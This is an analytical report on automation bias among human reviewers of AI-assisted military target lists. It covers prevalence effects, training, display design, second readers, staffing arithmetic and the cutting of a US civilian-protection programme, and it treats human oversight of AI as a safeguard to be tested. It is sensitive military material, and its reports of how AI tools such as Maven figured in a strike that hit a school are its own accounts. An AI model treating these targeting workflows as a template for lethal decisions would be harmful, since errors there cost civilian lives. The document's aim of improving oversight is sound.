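People may also recognise the evidence and still not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists classified a breast image and then chose how to manage the patient. The AI's estimate of the risk was sometimes wrong. In 19.4 per cent of the cases that trainees had classified correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. They classified the image wrongly but then chose the right management in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations.

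A targeting team could fail in the same way. An analyst might notice a sports court and a row of small gates, record both accurately, and still approve the compound as a target because the software classifies it as a confirmed naval site. Measuring only how often analysts describe an image correctly would miss this failure, so tests also need to score the final decision.

### Problems that raise no alert

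Errors of omission are harder to study because researchers have to measure a lack of attention. The closest evidence comes from research on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) summarise earlier experiments in which such software helped people find cancers when it was accurate. When it failed, people missed more cancers and raised more false alarms.

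The extra misses probably occur because an unmarked image looks safe. Staff may likewise search a target less carefully after an automatic check for schools has cleared it than if there had been no check. The check could then catch several schools and still cause staff to miss one they would have found without it.

More accurate software may make people worse at noticing its remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. This is reasonable up to a point, because somebody who has checked 500 recommendations and found them all correct has evidence that the software is reliable, and cannot be as suspicious of the next one as they were of the first.

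Better software can reduce the overall risk even if it makes reviewers complacent. Suppose one version wrongly recommends 20 protected sites as targets in a war and reviewers catch half of them, which leaves 10. A better version wrongly recommends only four, and its complacent reviewers catch one, which leaves three. The better version is safer because it makes fewer errors, but reviewers now catch only a quarter of them, rather than the half their earlier record would suggest. An army that tested its reviewers and then improved the software would have to test them again.

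### When protected sites are rare

The reviewer's task is harder still because most proposed targets really are military. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images often miss items that seldom appear, and later experiments have confirmed this prevalence effect many times. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that, across a wide range of tasks, making the item rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent.

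Psychologists separate two possible causes. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well a person can tell the two kinds of image apart. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the person demands before reporting the item. If *H* is the share of protected sites that a reviewer flags and *F* is the share of military sites flagged by mistake, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

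where *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who flags 90 per cent of protected sites and 10 per cent of military ones has a *d′* of about 2.56 and a *c* of 0. If *c* rises to 0.8 and *d′* stays the same, the reviewer flags only about 68 per cent of protected sites and 2 per cent of military ones. Misses have tripled, although the reviewer's eyesight and skill are unchanged.

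That reviewer now makes fewer mistakes overall. On a list of 1,000 sites of which 10 are protected, total mistakes drop from about 100 to about 22 because there are far fewer false alarms, but the number of schools and hospitals missed rises from one to about three. A headquarters that judged its reviewers by overall accuracy, or by how rarely they held up a valid target, would reward this change.

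Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When items were rare, people became more inclined to answer "absent", with their criterion shifting by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to distinguish present from absent items, did not change significantly. The professionals studied, who were radiologists and airport security officers, did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

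The effect was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, because constant feedback showed them that "absent" was nearly always correct. Target reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people have instead begun to apply the rare label more freely.

In most of these experiments, the item appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of images. Protected sites on a well-kept target list could be much rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players search baggage for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the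 time. If one proposed target in 1,000 were a school, schools would fall in the second group. The players had less at stake than target analysts and were looking for 78 different items at once, so the exact figures will not apply to target review.

Some studies found that rarity had less effect on misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that letting people correct their responses readily reduced misses, which suggests that many misses are hasty reactions. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, though the task may have been too easy to reveal one. An analyst with an hour for each compound has time to correct a hasty answer, while one with only a minute is closer to the people in the original experiments.

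Protected sites are rare among proposed targets, so reviewers learn from experience to expect that a building is probably military. When the software also labels it military, automation bias makes them more likely to agree. Researchers have begun to study the combined effect of rarity and automation bias in mammography. For example, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the software's marks.

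### Whether a team beats its better member

People can make all these errors and still be useful if they catch more mistakes than they introduce. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

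People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own where the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both patterns with one research group's experiments, which shared the same design and used an AI that was 73 per cent accurate in each task. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the better people are at a task, the better they are at judging when to overrule the AI.

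In the Pentagon's figures from 2024, human analysts were 84 per cent accurate and Maven about 60 per cent, which would make image recognition a task where human review helps. Software has improved quickly since then. If it becomes better than analysts at telling schools from barracks, the same pattern predicts that giving a person the final say will, on average, make the classification worse.

That would not settle whether to remove the human reviewer. The experiments mostly scored overall accuracy, which can rise while a team misses more of the rare protected sites. A reviewer may also have local or legal knowledge that the software lacks, whereas people and AI in these experiments usually judged the same material. The result is still a problem for anyone who treats human approval as a safeguard in itself, because a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combinations,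 and on average the combinations did not outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone.

### The experiment still missing

None of these studies tested working target analysts on real site images with software that was occasionally wrong about a school. The cadets came from the right profession but judged aircraft. The radiologists had the right kind of skill, but they were reading X-rays, and nearly a third of the advice they received was wrong. Each result sheds light on one part of the problem, and combining them requires guessing how the parts interact.

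A direct test could use files on the same kinds of buildings as the proposed test of image recognition, including schools and clinics in former barracks. Analysts from several headquarters would review them at their normal pace, half with the software they use at work and half without it. In some files the software would recommend a protected site as a target, and in others it would run its usual checks and fail to warn of one. The researchers would record whether each analyst approved the site. They would also record whether the analyst opened an older image or searched for the building's name, since a correct refusal could be a lucky guess. The files would have to stay on a training system so that nobody mistakes one for a live target.

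Such a test takes a lot of analyst time if protected sites are kept rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a miss rate of 30 per cent from one of 20 per cent, researchers would need about 290 reviews of protected sites in each group. If one file in 100 is protected, that means 29,000 reviews per group. At ten minutes each, the two groups together would need nearly 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six analysts. The true figure would be higher, because reviews by the same analyst are not independent. Researchers could reduce the hours by making protected sites more common, but analysts would soon learn to expect them and would be more watchful than they are with a real target list.

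## What training and better design can change

An army whose reviewers miss schools and hospitals can train the reviewers, change what they see on screen, or add more people to the review. Researchers have tested most of these measures, but mainly on doctors, students and baggage screeners. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, and medicine was the most common field. A few used defence tasks, such as managing drones or identifying aircraft, but none of the 35 involved deciding whether a building was a lawful target.

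### Teaching people about AI

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems in order to reduce automation bias. It is less certain whether training reduces that bias.

The most relevant trial took place in Pakistan in 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 of them worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either sound suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in them. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the software, and those given the flawed advice scored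 significantly lower.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result cannot show whether the course helped, only that the doctors were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of teaching. The West Point results also do not isolate training as the reason the cadets did better than civilians.

Knowledge of the subject may do more than knowledge of AI to keep people from relying on it too much. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Kücking and colleagues in which 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds with software. Those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with its false recommendations. In a small experiment by Dikmen and Burns, students given background knowledge about lending relied less on wrong loan predictions. In the breast-imaging simulation described in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*,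 the odds of automation bias among the more advanced trainees were about a tenth of those among the juniors, though only 20 trainees took part.

If findings from medicine and banking also hold for targeting, an analyst would gain more from a week studying how Iranian schools look from above and how owners convert barracks than from a week studying neural networks. A course on buildings would be useful even if it did not reduce automation bias.

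### Practice in which the software fails

Being warned that software makes mistakes has little effect compared with experiencing one. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, who ran a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and proposed a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In practice sessions, the aid worked perfectly for one group. For the other group, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told the students afterwards which faults they had missed.

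In the main test, the aid worked for nine faults and then stayed silent about the tenth. About eight of the ten students who had only been warned missed that fault (80 per cent), compared with about two of the eleven who had practised with failures (18 per cent). With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain. By the next silent failure the gap had almost disappeared, because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first one. Practice lets target reviewers experience their first failure without anyone dying, whereas in a real operation that failure may lead to the destruction of a school, and the reviewer may never hear about it.

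On the last fault in the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and about 74 per cent of the students followed it. Practice made no difference, because it had taught them to watch for missing alarms rather than to question the aid's advice. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful while the aid was silent. Target reviewers would therefore need to practise both with files in which the software recommends a school as a target and with files in which its automatic check fails to warn of one.

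In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey later used the same simulator with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them one at the end. Of those who had not seen the aid fail before, 20.4 per cent followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had. The benefit lasted through up to 20 correct diagnoses over about two hours, but the experiment does not show whether it would last for months.

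Eleven students made the final mistake. Five of them had opened all the data they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but four of those five seemed not to have taken it in. An audit log would have recorded all five as having checked. Similarly, a log showing that an analyst opened a recent image does not prove that the analyst noticed the playground in it.

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Experiments from Manzey's laboratory support this for instructions. They support a weaker claim for practice, because experiencing automation failures sharply reduced errors among the students tested but did not eliminate them. The students could also check every diagnosis against live data with a few mouse clicks, an advantage that target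 reviewers often lack.

In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues that Romeo and Conti summarise, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors of over-reliance but later underestimated the system. Training should therefore show analysts the software's failures early and then show where it is reliable, or they may start to dismiss its correct warnings. Medical schools have begun to combine teaching about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked through cases with a chatbot.

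### Short practice with many rare items

Practice can also counter the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Volunteers searched 1,000 X-rays of luggage, 2 per cent of which contained a weapon, and received no feedback. At intervals the researchers inserted ten short blocks of 40 bags, half with a weapon, and told the volunteers after each bag whether they had been right. With this practice, the volunteers missed weapons no more often when weapons were rare than in the blocks where they were common.

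*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, and that only the bursts improved detection of rare items. The bursts also increased false alarms. Later studies tested bursts on working baggage screeners and on laboratory staff who examine cells for cervical cancer. Both groups became more willing to report a problem and better at telling images with a problem from those without. Chen and Howe warn that the effect wears off over a few dozen images, so an analyst with a long list would need several bursts a day.

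On the earlier list of 1,000 sites with 10 protected, a reviewer whose criterion has drifted to 0.8 catches about seven of the protected sites. If bursts of practice bring the criterion back to 0, the reviewer catches nine but wrongly flags about 80 more military sites. A false alarm in medicine can mean a biopsy for a healthy patient, but in targeting it usually means a request for a new photograph. Making 40 extra requests for each additional protected site caught would be worthwhile for any target that can wait.

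Stronger feedback moves the criterion further. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found more real items after researchers falsely told them they had missed some. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. An army should not deceive its analysts this way, because they would stop believing any feedback once they found out.

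### Test items in live work

Airport screening software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real bags and shows the screener afterwards which ones were tests. The tests make threats seem less rare and let supervisors see which screeners miss them.

Chen and Howe compared adding test images with adding a second reader in a laboratory version of breast screening, keeping the workload equal. In one arrangement, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add test images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. Participants knew about the test images and received feedback only on those. In the more realistic of the two experiments, test images raised both correct detections and false alarms, and participants distinguished targets about as well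 as under double reading. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

That result is less discouraging for targeting than for medicine, because a false alarm does less damage. The number of test items is a bigger obstacle. To reach 44 per cent, the researchers had to add about seven test images for every ten real ones, and no headquarters would accept that ratio. Planting a few files a week would do little to make schools seem common, but it would still show how often reviewers miss a school.

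The choice of test items also matters. In Wolfe's experiments, seeing tools frequently helped people find a rare tool, but seeing water bottles in 44 per cent of bags did not help them find guns, which appeared in 1 per cent. If an army used only schools with bright playgrounds as test items, its analysts might not get better at finding clinics. The test items should also include clinics, places of worship and converted barracks.

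Planting fictitious targets in a live system to test reviewers is dangerous because one could be passed on for a strike. The software would have to withdraw each planted file as soon as the reviewer decided on it, and the strike planning system should reject its coordinates. Staff would also have to treat every flagged school as real until the software revealed that it was a test, because anyone who assumes it is a test could let a strike on a real school go ahead.

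### Judging the site before seeing the answer

Software can withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which 199 people chose ingredients to substitute in meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. All three arrangements reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with displays that only added an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. However, people liked them less and tended to give higher ratings to the displays they performed worse with. An army that chose its software by user preference might well choose the less safe version.

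Other experiments found the same main effect. When Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge a defendant's guilt, those who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues also found a drawback to judging first. Radiologists and cardiologists were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's advice first, although wrong advice influenced them more. Some doctors who judged first stuck to their own wrong answers, while others came to trust the software too much after it had agreed with them.

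Other information besides the AI's recommendation can influence a reviewer's judgement in advance. A reviewer who has already read "naval facility" in the target record will probably judge the site to be one, and the software will then appear to confirm that judgement. The reviewer should therefore see the images and a map before the record's label, the nominating officer's summary or the recommendation. An experiment by Selten and colleagues with 124 police officers suggests why this order matters. The officers showed no general deference to AI, but were more inclined to follow recommendations that matched their own judgement.

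The arrangement also has to give people enough time. Cao and colleagues found that people moved closer to the AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it, while a longer look beforehand made them trust their own judgement more.

### Prompts, effort and signatures

A prompt can require reviewers to give a reason or a second source before they approve a target. The evidence that this would improve decisions is indirect. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people selected job candidates with the help of AI, and those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Telling participants that the AI could err made them check more. But careful people may decide better for other reasons, so the link between checking and better decisions does not prove that forced checking would help.

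Designers should pay as much attention to the effort each choice takes as to the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If approving a target takes one click and objecting to it takes a form, the software therefore encourages approval. It should instead let reviewers suspend a target with one click and require them to fill in the form to approve it.

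Analysts under pressure will soon learn to paste the same sentence into a box marked "reason". They will find it harder to evade questions they can answer only by checking, such as when the newest image was taken, how many entrances the site has, or who occupies it according to a source outside military databases.

Requiring an officer's signature seems to add little. In an experiment on choosing job candidates, Kupfer and colleagues found that emphasising people's responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy for automation bias. Approving a strike is very different from choosing job candidates, and the threat of a court martial might make an officer check more carefully. But nobody should count the signature as a separate check without evidence that it changes what officers do.

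### Dates, explanations and confidence scores

Reviewers need to know that a photograph is old before they can discount it. The display should give the date and origin of the observation behind each claim, so that three reports based on the same 2013 entry appear as one source. Direct experimental evidence for this is thin. Kupfer and colleagues did find that people spent less time examining the details when software combined them into one overall score, but their decisions were no worse. Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts before the Iran campaign, and they could bypass such a display too. Blocking the strike when an observation passes its expiry date would be a stronger measure.

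Explanations of an AI's recommendations are a popular remedy for automation bias, but they have a poor record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations do not consistently reduce the bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heat maps that marked areas the AI had flagged as suspicious. The maps helped only when the AI was right, and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas. Naiseh and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation with people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and none significantly improved their ability to spot wrong advice.

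Explanations can help when they make the answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this with 731 people solving mazes, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the wider research similarly. A maze solver can follow a highlighted path and see whether it hits a wall. An explanation such as "walled compound, watchtower, close to port" gives a target reviewer no comparable way to check the answer, and it makes a false classification sound better supported. An explanation such as "Classified as military because of a 2013 database entry; newest image from 2019" would be more useful because it shows the reviewer what to check next.

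Documents that describe a system's training data and known weaknesses have also had mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche found that they reduced automation bias in some experiments and had no effect in others. A reviewer of targets could at least learn from such a document that the software had been trained on few images from Iran.

A confidence score might direct attention to doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed a randomised trial of such a display for doctors trained in AI. According to DecenTrialz, a website that lists clinical trials, the display states how accurate the model usually is and uses a colour to signal confidence in each case. The approach depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Software that has classified an old picture correctly may be very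 confident about a building that has since changed, and a green label would then discourage the reviewer from making a necessary check. The score would therefore have to fall as the evidence aged.

In the one defence experiment that tested feedback on trust, Tatasciore and Loft asked 160 undergraduates to manage uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. Some received feedback meant to match their trust to the adviser's reliability, but they did not become better at recognising wrong advice.

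### Second readers and challenge teams

Two reviewers catch more errors than one only if they make different mistakes. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree. But Chen and Howe report that Wolfe's team found double reading a poor remedy for the prevalence effect, because when one searcher missed an item, the other usually missed it too.

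If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of protected sites and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent. But some sites are hard for every reviewer, such as a converted barracks in an old photograph. If half the sites are easy, with a miss rate of 5 per cent, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 55 per cent, each reviewer still misses 30 per cent on average, but both miss about 15 per cent, and nearly all of those are hard sites.

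The second reviewer would add more by working from different evidence, such as a newer image or local websites, without knowing the first reviewer's decision. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so two people who look at the same recommendation may make the same mistake. A language model used as a reviewer may not be independent either. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether models that audit computer code rely too heavily on assurances from another program, and an army that used one model to check another's targets would need to find out whether its checking model does the same.

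A challenge team goes further because its job is to argue that the site is civilian. It would carry out the systematic search for signs of civilian life that Lewis and Ilachinski found missing, looking for a school's name, its entrances and children in its yard. It would also have given the intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target a formal way to raise that doubt.

The argument for challenge teams in targeting rests on past mistakes of this kind, not on trials. The teams are most likely to fail by becoming a formality. Commanders will stop listening to a team that objects to every target, and a team without the power to delay a strike can only record its objections. A team should be able to delay a strike until someone obtains a newer image of the target, and supervisors should judge it by how many planted files it catches and how many military sites it wrongly holds up.

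### One target with a seven-year-old image

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer receives a file on a walled compound near a port. The target record lists it as a naval facility, the only satellite image is seven years old, and the software recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The compound is now a school. How much each training or design measure can help depends mainly on whether the school opened before the image was taken.

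| Measure | School visible in the old image | School opened after the image |
|---|---|---|
| Course on AI | May prompt a closer look | May prompt a question about the image's age |
| Practice with failures | Encourages the reviewer to test the recommendation against the image | Helps only if the exercises included outdated images |
| Bursts of practice and test items | Make the reviewer readier to report the sports court as a sign of a school | Little help, since the image shows no school |
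| Own judgement first, label hidden | Good chance of "school" or "unclear" | Reviewer records "barracks", and the software seems to confirm it |
| Required outside source | A map or website may name the school | The same, and one of the few measures that can reveal the error |
| Date and origin shown | Little direct help | Show that no evidence covers the last seven years |
| Explanation | May draw attention to an old watchtower and away from the court | Useful if it identifies the old entry as the basis |
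| Confidence score | 0.94 discourages a second look | The same |
| Second reader | May catch a lapse of attention | Makes the same mistake unless given newer evidence |
| Challenge team | Looks for the court and the gates | Asks for a new image or searches for the occupant |

Measures that make reviewers more observant mostly help in the first case. In the second case, an attentive reviewer could still approve the target because the photograph correctly shows what used to be there. Only new evidence can correct that error, so the useful measures are those that make someone collect it.

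If planners did use pictures from about 2019, the Minab strike belongs to the first case, and a reviewer who looked at the image before reading the label would have had a fair chance of noticing the play areas.

An army could start by hiding the label at first, showing the date of the evidence, and requiring one outside source before approval. These changes need new software but little extra staff training, and together they cover both cases. They would still fail for an unmapped school that opened after the last picture was taken, unless someone saw the date and ordered a new picture.

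### A trial in ordinary work

A laboratory test in which protected sites were as rare as they are in practice would need tens of thousands of reviews. Planting files on protected sites among the analysts' real work would avoid most of that extra work, because the real files would supply the military sites. Suppose 40 analysts each review 100 files a week, one of which is planted. Half the analysts use their usual display, and the other half see the image before the label, see the date of every source, and must cite an outside source to approve.

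Six weeks would produce 240 reviews of planted sites, or 120 in each group. If the reviews were independent, that would be enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30 to 15 per cent. Reviews by the same analyst are not independent, so the trial would have to run longer. The researchers should assign whole teams to one display or the other, because colleagues who sit together will share tips.

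Some planted files should show the school in an old image, and others should contain an image from before it opened. The software should recommend the strike in some files and fail to warn in others. Both errors should be included because the spacecraft experiments suggest that people can learn to catch one without getting better at catching the other. The researchers would count missed schools and hospitals, strikes on military sites wrongly delayed, and minutes spent on each file.

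A second trial could test practice with failures in the same way, using files planted one week, three months and six months after the training. If the benefit had disappeared by the third month, the army would have to repeat the exercise several times a year or rely on the display instead. Both trials could run in peacetime during routine revalidation of target records, when no strike depends on the answer and staff can correct a record as soon as someone flags a school.

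## Whether checking keeps up with the speed and number of strikes

Fresh photographs, map searches and second readers take time that commanders at war may not allow. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. In Yemen the year before, they carried out just over 1,000 strikes in a seven-week campaign against the Houthi movement, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

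### Targets, strikes and Maven's share

On 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association. That is about 340 a day, a third of the first day's number. Hudson's figure of 13,500 is for strikes, and some targets need more than one, so the two figures are compatible.

Hudson's claim that Maven "supported" almost all of those strikes leaves Maven's role unclear. It may have proposed a target, ranked it, or only displayed it on an officer's map. Accounts of what Claude, the language model inside Maven, does also differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts may describe the same work, since an officer can turn a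 point of interest into a target with a few clicks.

No public source shows how many of the 1,000 targets were new discoveries and how many were old database entries that the software had moved up the list. Reviewers would need to know this because they have to establish what a new site is, but whether an old one has changed.

The Arms Control Association reports that, after a strike, the system can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The number of people available to check the targets is then more likely to limit the pace of strikes than the supply of targets is.

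### Minutes per target

Central Command has not published how many people reviewed targets that day, so this example uses an invented staffing level. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each have 14,400 minutes in total. For 1,000 targets, that is about 14 minutes per target, or seven if two people must examine each one separately. At the campaign's average pace, they would have 42 minutes per target.

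Fourteen minutes is enough for a reviewer to make a useful check if a recent image and a local map are already on the screen, but too short to order a new photograph or find somebody who knows the town. Reviewers do not have to divide their time equally. If 800 of the targets have images from the past month and take five minutes each, the other 200 can have 52 minutes each. Giving all 1,000 targets 52 minutes would take 72 reviewers.

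Software can also save reviewers time by collecting the evidence. Suppose each target once took an hour, with 45 minutes to assemble the file and 15 to judge it, so that the 20 reviewers handled 240 targets a day. If software cuts the assembly to one minute, they can spend 59 minutes judging each of the 240, or keep spending 15 minutes on each and handle 900.

Reviewers will make more mistakes when they check more targets, even if they give each one the same care. If 1 per cent of proposed targets are protected sites and reviewers miss 30 per cent of those, they approve about 0.7 protected sites a day at the old pace and 2.7 at the new one. To keep the figure at 0.7 at the new pace, they would have to cut their miss rate from 30 per cent to 8 per cent.

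Accounts of the Iran campaign suggest that commanders used the time they saved mainly to carry out more strikes. The Arms Control Association reports that US officials regard the speed as a military advantage because it let them disable Iranian forces faster than Iran could rebuild them. This is a serious argument, particularly for missile launchers that will fire or move within the hour. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House replied that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply rely on the machine's output.

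Staff may also have thought the software was doing the checking. According to Erfan, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag the stale or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are accurate, these users and the maker each expected the other to find outdated records.

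### Why old targets still cause a rush

Planners have years to study a fixed site, and nothing about the site itself requires them to check it in 14 minutes. Factories are fixed sites, for example, and the White House total includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. But before a strike, planners have to redo the work they did years ago, and if they have put this off for the whole list, they have to recheck every site at once.

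Suppose a list has 5,000 old entries and each takes half an hour to recheck. That is 2,500 hours of work, or more than ten days for 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day. With three days' notice of war, they would finish 1,440 entries and have 3,560 left.

The staff could, however, finish rechecking the full list after the war begins. The 1,000 targets for the first day would take 500 staff hours, or about two days, which fits the usual practice of reviewing a target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. After that, 340 targets a day would take 170 of the 240 staff hours available daily. A modest staff could therefore keep up with a campaign of this size if commanders struck only targets it had already rechecked.

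The half-hour estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a recent image exists. Satellites and analysts would also be looking for launchers and assessing damage. But striking an unchecked fixed site can usually wait until the third or tenth day, even if commanders want to hit aircraft and launchers immediately, before the enemy can disperse them.

In March, General Alexus Grynkewich, who heads US forces in Europe, told senators that the military has "robust standards" and regularly refreshes its intelligence on targets, The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reports. The bypassed alerts suggest that the military had not refreshed its intelligence on many Iranian sites.

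### The US civilian-protection programme

Before the war, the Pentagon had begun to employ people specifically to look for civilians around its targets. The August 2022 plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by September 2025, according to the department's internal watchdog (DoD Inspector General, 2026). One objective was to reduce target misidentification and the biases behind it. The Army reopened a school for red teams, which challenge a plan or an identification from outside, and the Joint Special Operations Command added training on bias to its mission rehearsals.

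Congress also required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train the commands and collect lessons from past incidents. The center gave basic training to 212 people, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

The programme was slow to hire, and its steering committee did not assign responsibility for individual actions until December 2024. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed four. In March 2024, GAO had recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to show the plan's effect. The Pentagon disagreed, so when the cuts came nobody could say how many mistaken strikes the programme had prevented.

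Early in 2025 Hegseth asked the heads of the major commands to choose between cutting 65 per cent of the civilian protection programme's staff, keeping only one small office in Washington, and closing the programme. Rose and Allam (2026) obtained the results for *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Nine commands chose the 65 per cent cut, the mildest option, and two rejected all three and asked to keep the full programme. Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its programme staff and warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification and reduced battlespace awareness".

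The Inspector General found that Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the programme shrank anyway. The steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for a civilian-harm database that was due in October 2025, and many specialists left or changed jobs. The Center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Turse. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Hegseth that Central Command's team had fallen from ten to one full-time post, and that the cuts had removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets.

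The figures of 16 and ten for the original team may refer to different dates, or one may count authorised posts and the other the people filling them. The command has disputed the figure of one, and The Independent reports that the command brought back a handful of posts during the Iran operations. No account suggests that the team was close to its former size when the war began.

Officials gave several reasons. The Advocate reports that the acting Army secretary called the programme redundant in a February 2025 memo, though the Joint Staff disagreed. Current and former officials told Rose and Allam that Hegseth thought the focus on civilians was "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality". The under secretary for policy told the Inspector General that the Center satisfied the law because it still had full-time staff, and that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

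The redundancy argument has some force, because targeting officers and lawyers already have a duty to check for civilians. But those officers usually start from a record that presents the site as military, whereas a civilian-harm specialist starts by asking who lives or works there. The commanders' answers also weaken the argument, because they had to fight with whatever staff remained and had no obvious reason to defend an office that merely duplicated others. The Inspector General rejected the under secretary's answer on the law and warned that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. A Just Security analysis concludes that the Pentagon is breaking both the policy and federal law.

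Even a full team would have been too small to examine the first day's 1,000 targets that day. In 12 hours, 16 people would have had less than 12 minutes per target, ten people about seven minutes, and one person 43 seconds. The team's best chance to find the school would have been in the months before the war, when it could have searched the compounds on the target list for schools and clinics.

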